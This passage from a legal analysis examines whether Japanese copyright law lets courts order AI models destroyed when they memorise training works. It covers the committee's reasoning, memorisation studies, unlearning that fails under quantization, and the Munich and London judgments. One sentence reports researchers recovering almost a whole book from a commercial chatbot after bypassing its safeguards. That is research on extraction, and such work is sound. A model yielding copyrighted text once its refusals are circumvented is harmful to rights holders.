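- machines or tools used exclusively for the infringing act, such as printing plates for those copies.

The committee considers that an ordinary model fits none of these three categories. A model consists of numerical parameters, which in many cases are not a copy of any training work, so the committee rules out the first two. It rules out the third because a model can normally produce material that does not resemble its training works.

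The committee's reasoning is open to question because it does not explain why something "made by" infringement has to be a copy itself. If a developer infringes copyright by copying thousands of drawings and then trains a model on them, the illustrator could argue that the infringement made the model, since the model would not exist without the copies. One possible reason for the committee's view is that the infringing act made only the copies in the dataset, and a separate step, the analysis of those copies, made the model. On that reading, infringement during training does not put the model at risk of destruction unless the drawings remain in it.

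### When a model counts as a copy

According to the committee, if a model is highly likely to generate material similar to a work it was trained on, a court may conclude that the work's creative expression remains in the model and that the model is legally a copy. The model would then fall into one of the first two categories. The committee adds that such a model might also count as a tool used exclusively for infringement, because it serves to generate infringing copies.

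The committee gives the same condition for both arguments, but they require different evidence. A chatbot that reproduces one song on request may contain a copy of that song, but it would be hard to call the chatbot a tool used exclusively for infringement, because people also use it for many lawful tasks. The exclusive-use argument suits a model that produces little except near copies.

According to one footnote, destruction will often be available if the developer had an enjoyment purpose, because such training is especially likely to produce a model that reproduces the works. However, that purpose is not enough by itself. If a developer tried to make a model reproduce certain drawings and failed, the copies made for training would still infringe, but the model might not contain the drawings.

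Under another footnote, a court cannot order the destruction of a model that is a copy if an exception in the Copyright Act covers that copy. For example, a hobbyist who trains a model on an illustrator's work for personal use may be able to rely on the private-copying exception. The committee points out that this exception does not allow the hobbyist to give the training data to others or put it online. The same reasoning should apply to a model that counts as a copy, so a hobbyist who uploaded one could lose the protection.

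A commercial developer would rely on Article 30-4 instead. If lawful training happens to leave a novel in a model's parameters, the developer could argue that the article covers that copy too. A rights holder might answer with Article 49, which Tamura discusses in connection with training data. If someone makes a copy under Article 30-4 and later uses it to let people enjoy the work, Article 49 treats that use as a new act of copying. The committee does not address whether this also applies to a model that outputs the novel to readers.

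### A general model and a single-artist model

Suppose one company trains a general image model on two billion pictures from the web, including 200 by a little-known illustrator. Another company takes an existing model and trains it further on those 200 pictures alone, intending to reproduce their expression. The illustrator asks a court to order both models destroyed.

| Condition | General model | Single-artist model |
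|---|---|---|
| Did the training copies infringe? | Probably not, because Article 30-4 normally applies | Yes, because the company had an enjoyment purpose, unless another exception applies |
| Does the model produce similar output with high probability? | Unlikely for any one of the 200 pictures | Likely, if the training worked as intended |
| Is the model a copy? | Probably not | Quite possibly |
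| Is it used exclusively for infringement? | No | Possibly, if nearly all its output is similar |
| What would destruction cost? | The whole general-purpose model | Only the additional training |

If the company meant the single-artist model to imitate only the illustrator's style, and the output does not reproduce the pictures' creative expression, the committee considers that Article 30-4 can still apply. If it does, the illustrator has no ground for demanding that the model be destroyed.

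Destruction is also easier to justify for the smaller model because the company can go back to the version it started with. If the company used LoRA, it may only have to delete a small add-on file. However, an order against the company would not remove copies that others had already downloaded. The illustrator would have to pursue those people separately.

The general model is a harder case when the work is famous. Tamura gives the example of Luffy, the hero of the manga *One Piece*. The web contains many pictures of him, often with his name nearby. Even if a model retains too little of each picture to reproduce it, it may retain the character's creative expression by learning from all of them together. Tamura accepts that this will happen fairly often, so a general model might be a copy of Luffy without being a copy of anything by the little-known illustrator.

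### Measuring what a model has memorised

Nobody can see a drawing by looking at a model's parameters, so a claimant needs indirect evidence that the model contains the work. Tamura describes a calculation by Kazuyuki Tanigawa, a law professor at Kwansei Gakuin University, that weighs against the claimant. Stable Diffusion learned from about two billion images but takes up only about four gigabytes, or roughly two bytes per image, which is far too little to store every picture. Tamura objects that the model learns many images together, so the average reveals little about how much it has retained of any particular one.

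Tests of the output are more informative. In June 2023, Tanigawa presented his own tests of Stable Diffusion to a study committee of Japan's Software Information Center. He chose examples from earlier research that had set out to find copied images, and generated 10,000 images for each prompt:

- When he used the caption of a training picture showing a sofa with a distinctively creased blanket, about 5% of the images reproduced the blanket.
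- When he entered the name Ann Graham Lotz, about 23% had almost the same composition and facial expression as a training photograph of her.

These prompts were unusually likely to produce copies. Tanigawa also described a study of images that ordinary users had generated, in which 1.2% passed a threshold for similarity to a training image. The committee has not said what counts as a high probability, but 1.2% is surely too low, and even 23% would be a weak basis for destroying a general model. A claimant would have a stronger case over a character that the model draws almost every time someone types its name.

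Language models can retain much more of some works. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues divided books into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, which are words or parts of words. They gave a model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. For that probability to reach one half, the model must give each correct token an average probability of about 98.6%, since 0.986 to the 50th power is about 0.5. A model could not plausibly do this by chance for long stretches of a novel.

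Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reached that threshold for passages covering 42% of the first Harry Potter book, but only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel. A court could therefore find that the model contains a copy of much of one book and almost none of the other. A court has to apply the test to each work separately, although destruction would remove the whole model.

Companies' safeguards also affect how much text people can extract from a model. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested commercial systems released in 2025. They recovered almost an entire book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, but only about 4% from GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue.

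Extraction tests are good evidence that the text remains in the model's parameters, because deliberate prompting does not explain how a model can continue a book word for word. They are weaker evidence that normal use will infringe, since a developer could object that ordinary users do not type in half a page of a novel or try to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. The committee accepts a similar objection on another question. When users deliberately cause similar output, it does not treat that output as evidence that the developer had an enjoyment purpose. The committee's phrase "high probability" does not separate whether the text remains in the parameters from whether normal use will infringe, so a court would have to consider each question separately.

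### Removing one work instead of the whole model

Instead of destruction, a rights holder could ask for an order that the developer remove one work's influence and keep the rest of the model. In a footnote, the committee concludes that courts would not normally grant this at present. It doubts that removal is technically feasible, and thinks that even if it is, it could take too much time and money. A developer could retrain the model without the work, but that would cost about as much as the original training.

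Researchers have developed cheaper methods, known as unlearning, which adjust an existing model so that it no longer produces certain material. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them on models that had learned from news articles and books. With methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. That figure rose to 83% when the researchers compressed the models by storing each parameter in four bits, a common way to run models on cheaper hardware.

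This result supports the committee's caution. A developer could show a court that a model no longer reproduces a book, but the model might reproduce the text again after someone compresses it. Unlearning may still be useful alongside an output filter, because reducing infringing output does not require erasing a work completely. But a court that ordered complete removal would need a reliable way to check whether the developer had complied.

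The committee's argument about cost is much less convincing for a small model. If a company has trained an add-on on 200 drawings by ten illustrators and one of them objects, the company can delete the add-on and train another on the remaining drawings. Retraining may cost about as much as the original training, but that was cheap. The committee limits its conclusion to present technology and to what courts would "normally" do, so the conclusion allows for an order to destroy a small model like this one, and for better unlearning methods to change the answer for large models.

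### Should lawful uses protect a model?

Tamura would protect any model that has substantial lawful uses. He thinks a court should in principle order neither the model's destruction nor the removal of a work's influence, even if the company offering the model is liable as an infringer, because the influence is so hard to remove completely. As with liability, he makes an exception for companies that specialise a model to reproduce particular works. A court should then be able to forbid that activity and order the model destroyed. The company could have avoided this by not specialising the model, so he gives priority to the copyright owner.

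Tamura and the committee would probably agree about the single-artist model, but they could disagree about a general model that draws Luffy whenever a user asks. Under the committee's test, the general model might count as a copy and could therefore be destroyed. Tamura would reject destruction because the model has so many other uses.

Tamura's approach spares courts from choosing a percentage, but it is hard to find in the wording of Article 112(2). Lawful uses matter when a court decides whether a tool is used "exclusively" for infringement, but the other two categories contain no exception for infringing copies that are also useful. The requirement that the measure be necessary is a better basis for his result. If blocking a few characters would prevent further infringement, destroying the whole model is unnecessary.

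This still leaves rights holders with little power over the most widely used models. The committee collected concerns from creators, including the fear that AI would learn from works they had spent a long time making and then produce infringing copies in large numbers. General models can do this on the largest scale, but they are the least likely to meet the conditions for destruction. The cost argument also gives the most protection to developers that have spent the most on training. Echi and Yokoyama reply that such developers could have left the work out of the training data, the suggestion that Tamura equates with a ban on machine learning.

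### The Munich and London judgments

In a German case, a rights holder made the strongest argument for a broader view of when a model is a copy. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that the models had memorised the lyrics and that the chatbot repeated large parts word for word in response to simple questions. Because it relies on simple questions, GEMA's argument avoids the objection that someone had to attack the system to extract the text.

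The Munich Regional Court largely agreed on 11 November 2025. According to the law firm CMS, the court found it enough that the model could produce recognisable lyrics, even though they existed only as probability values spread across many parameters. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, adds that the German text and data mining exception covered the copying needed to prepare training data, but not the memorisation of lyrics in the model.

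Days earlier, the English High Court had reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion. It rejected Getty Images' argument that the model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs, because the model's parameters neither contain nor reproduce the works, as The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports.

The Japanese committee takes a position between these judgments. Like the English court, it considers that a model's parameters are not usually a copy, but it accepts that they can be. Its requirement of a high probability may be stricter than the Munich test, depending on which prompts a court considers. Under the committee's position, a Japanese developer can also still argue that Article 30-4 covers any copy in the model, whereas the Munich court rejected the equivalent defence.

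The Munich court found a copy inside a model but did not order the model destroyed. GEMA had asked for an injunction, information and damages. TechnoLlama's commentary *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* reports that the court granted the injunction, ordered disclosure and left damages to be decided later. The court accepted that a developer cannot easily remove training data from a finished model, but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that compliance could involve output filters, licences or retraining future versions.

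Higher courts may change both results. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, and MME (2026), a Swiss law firm, notes that the case could reach the Court of Justice of the European Union. That month, the English judge gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy.

If Japanese songwriters sued on similar facts, they could argue that the model contains their lyrics because the chatbot repeats them word for word. They would still have to overcome the developer's defence under Article 30-4 and show that destroying the model was necessary. If the case involved only nine authors' lyrics, a court would probably prefer to have the company block those lyrics.
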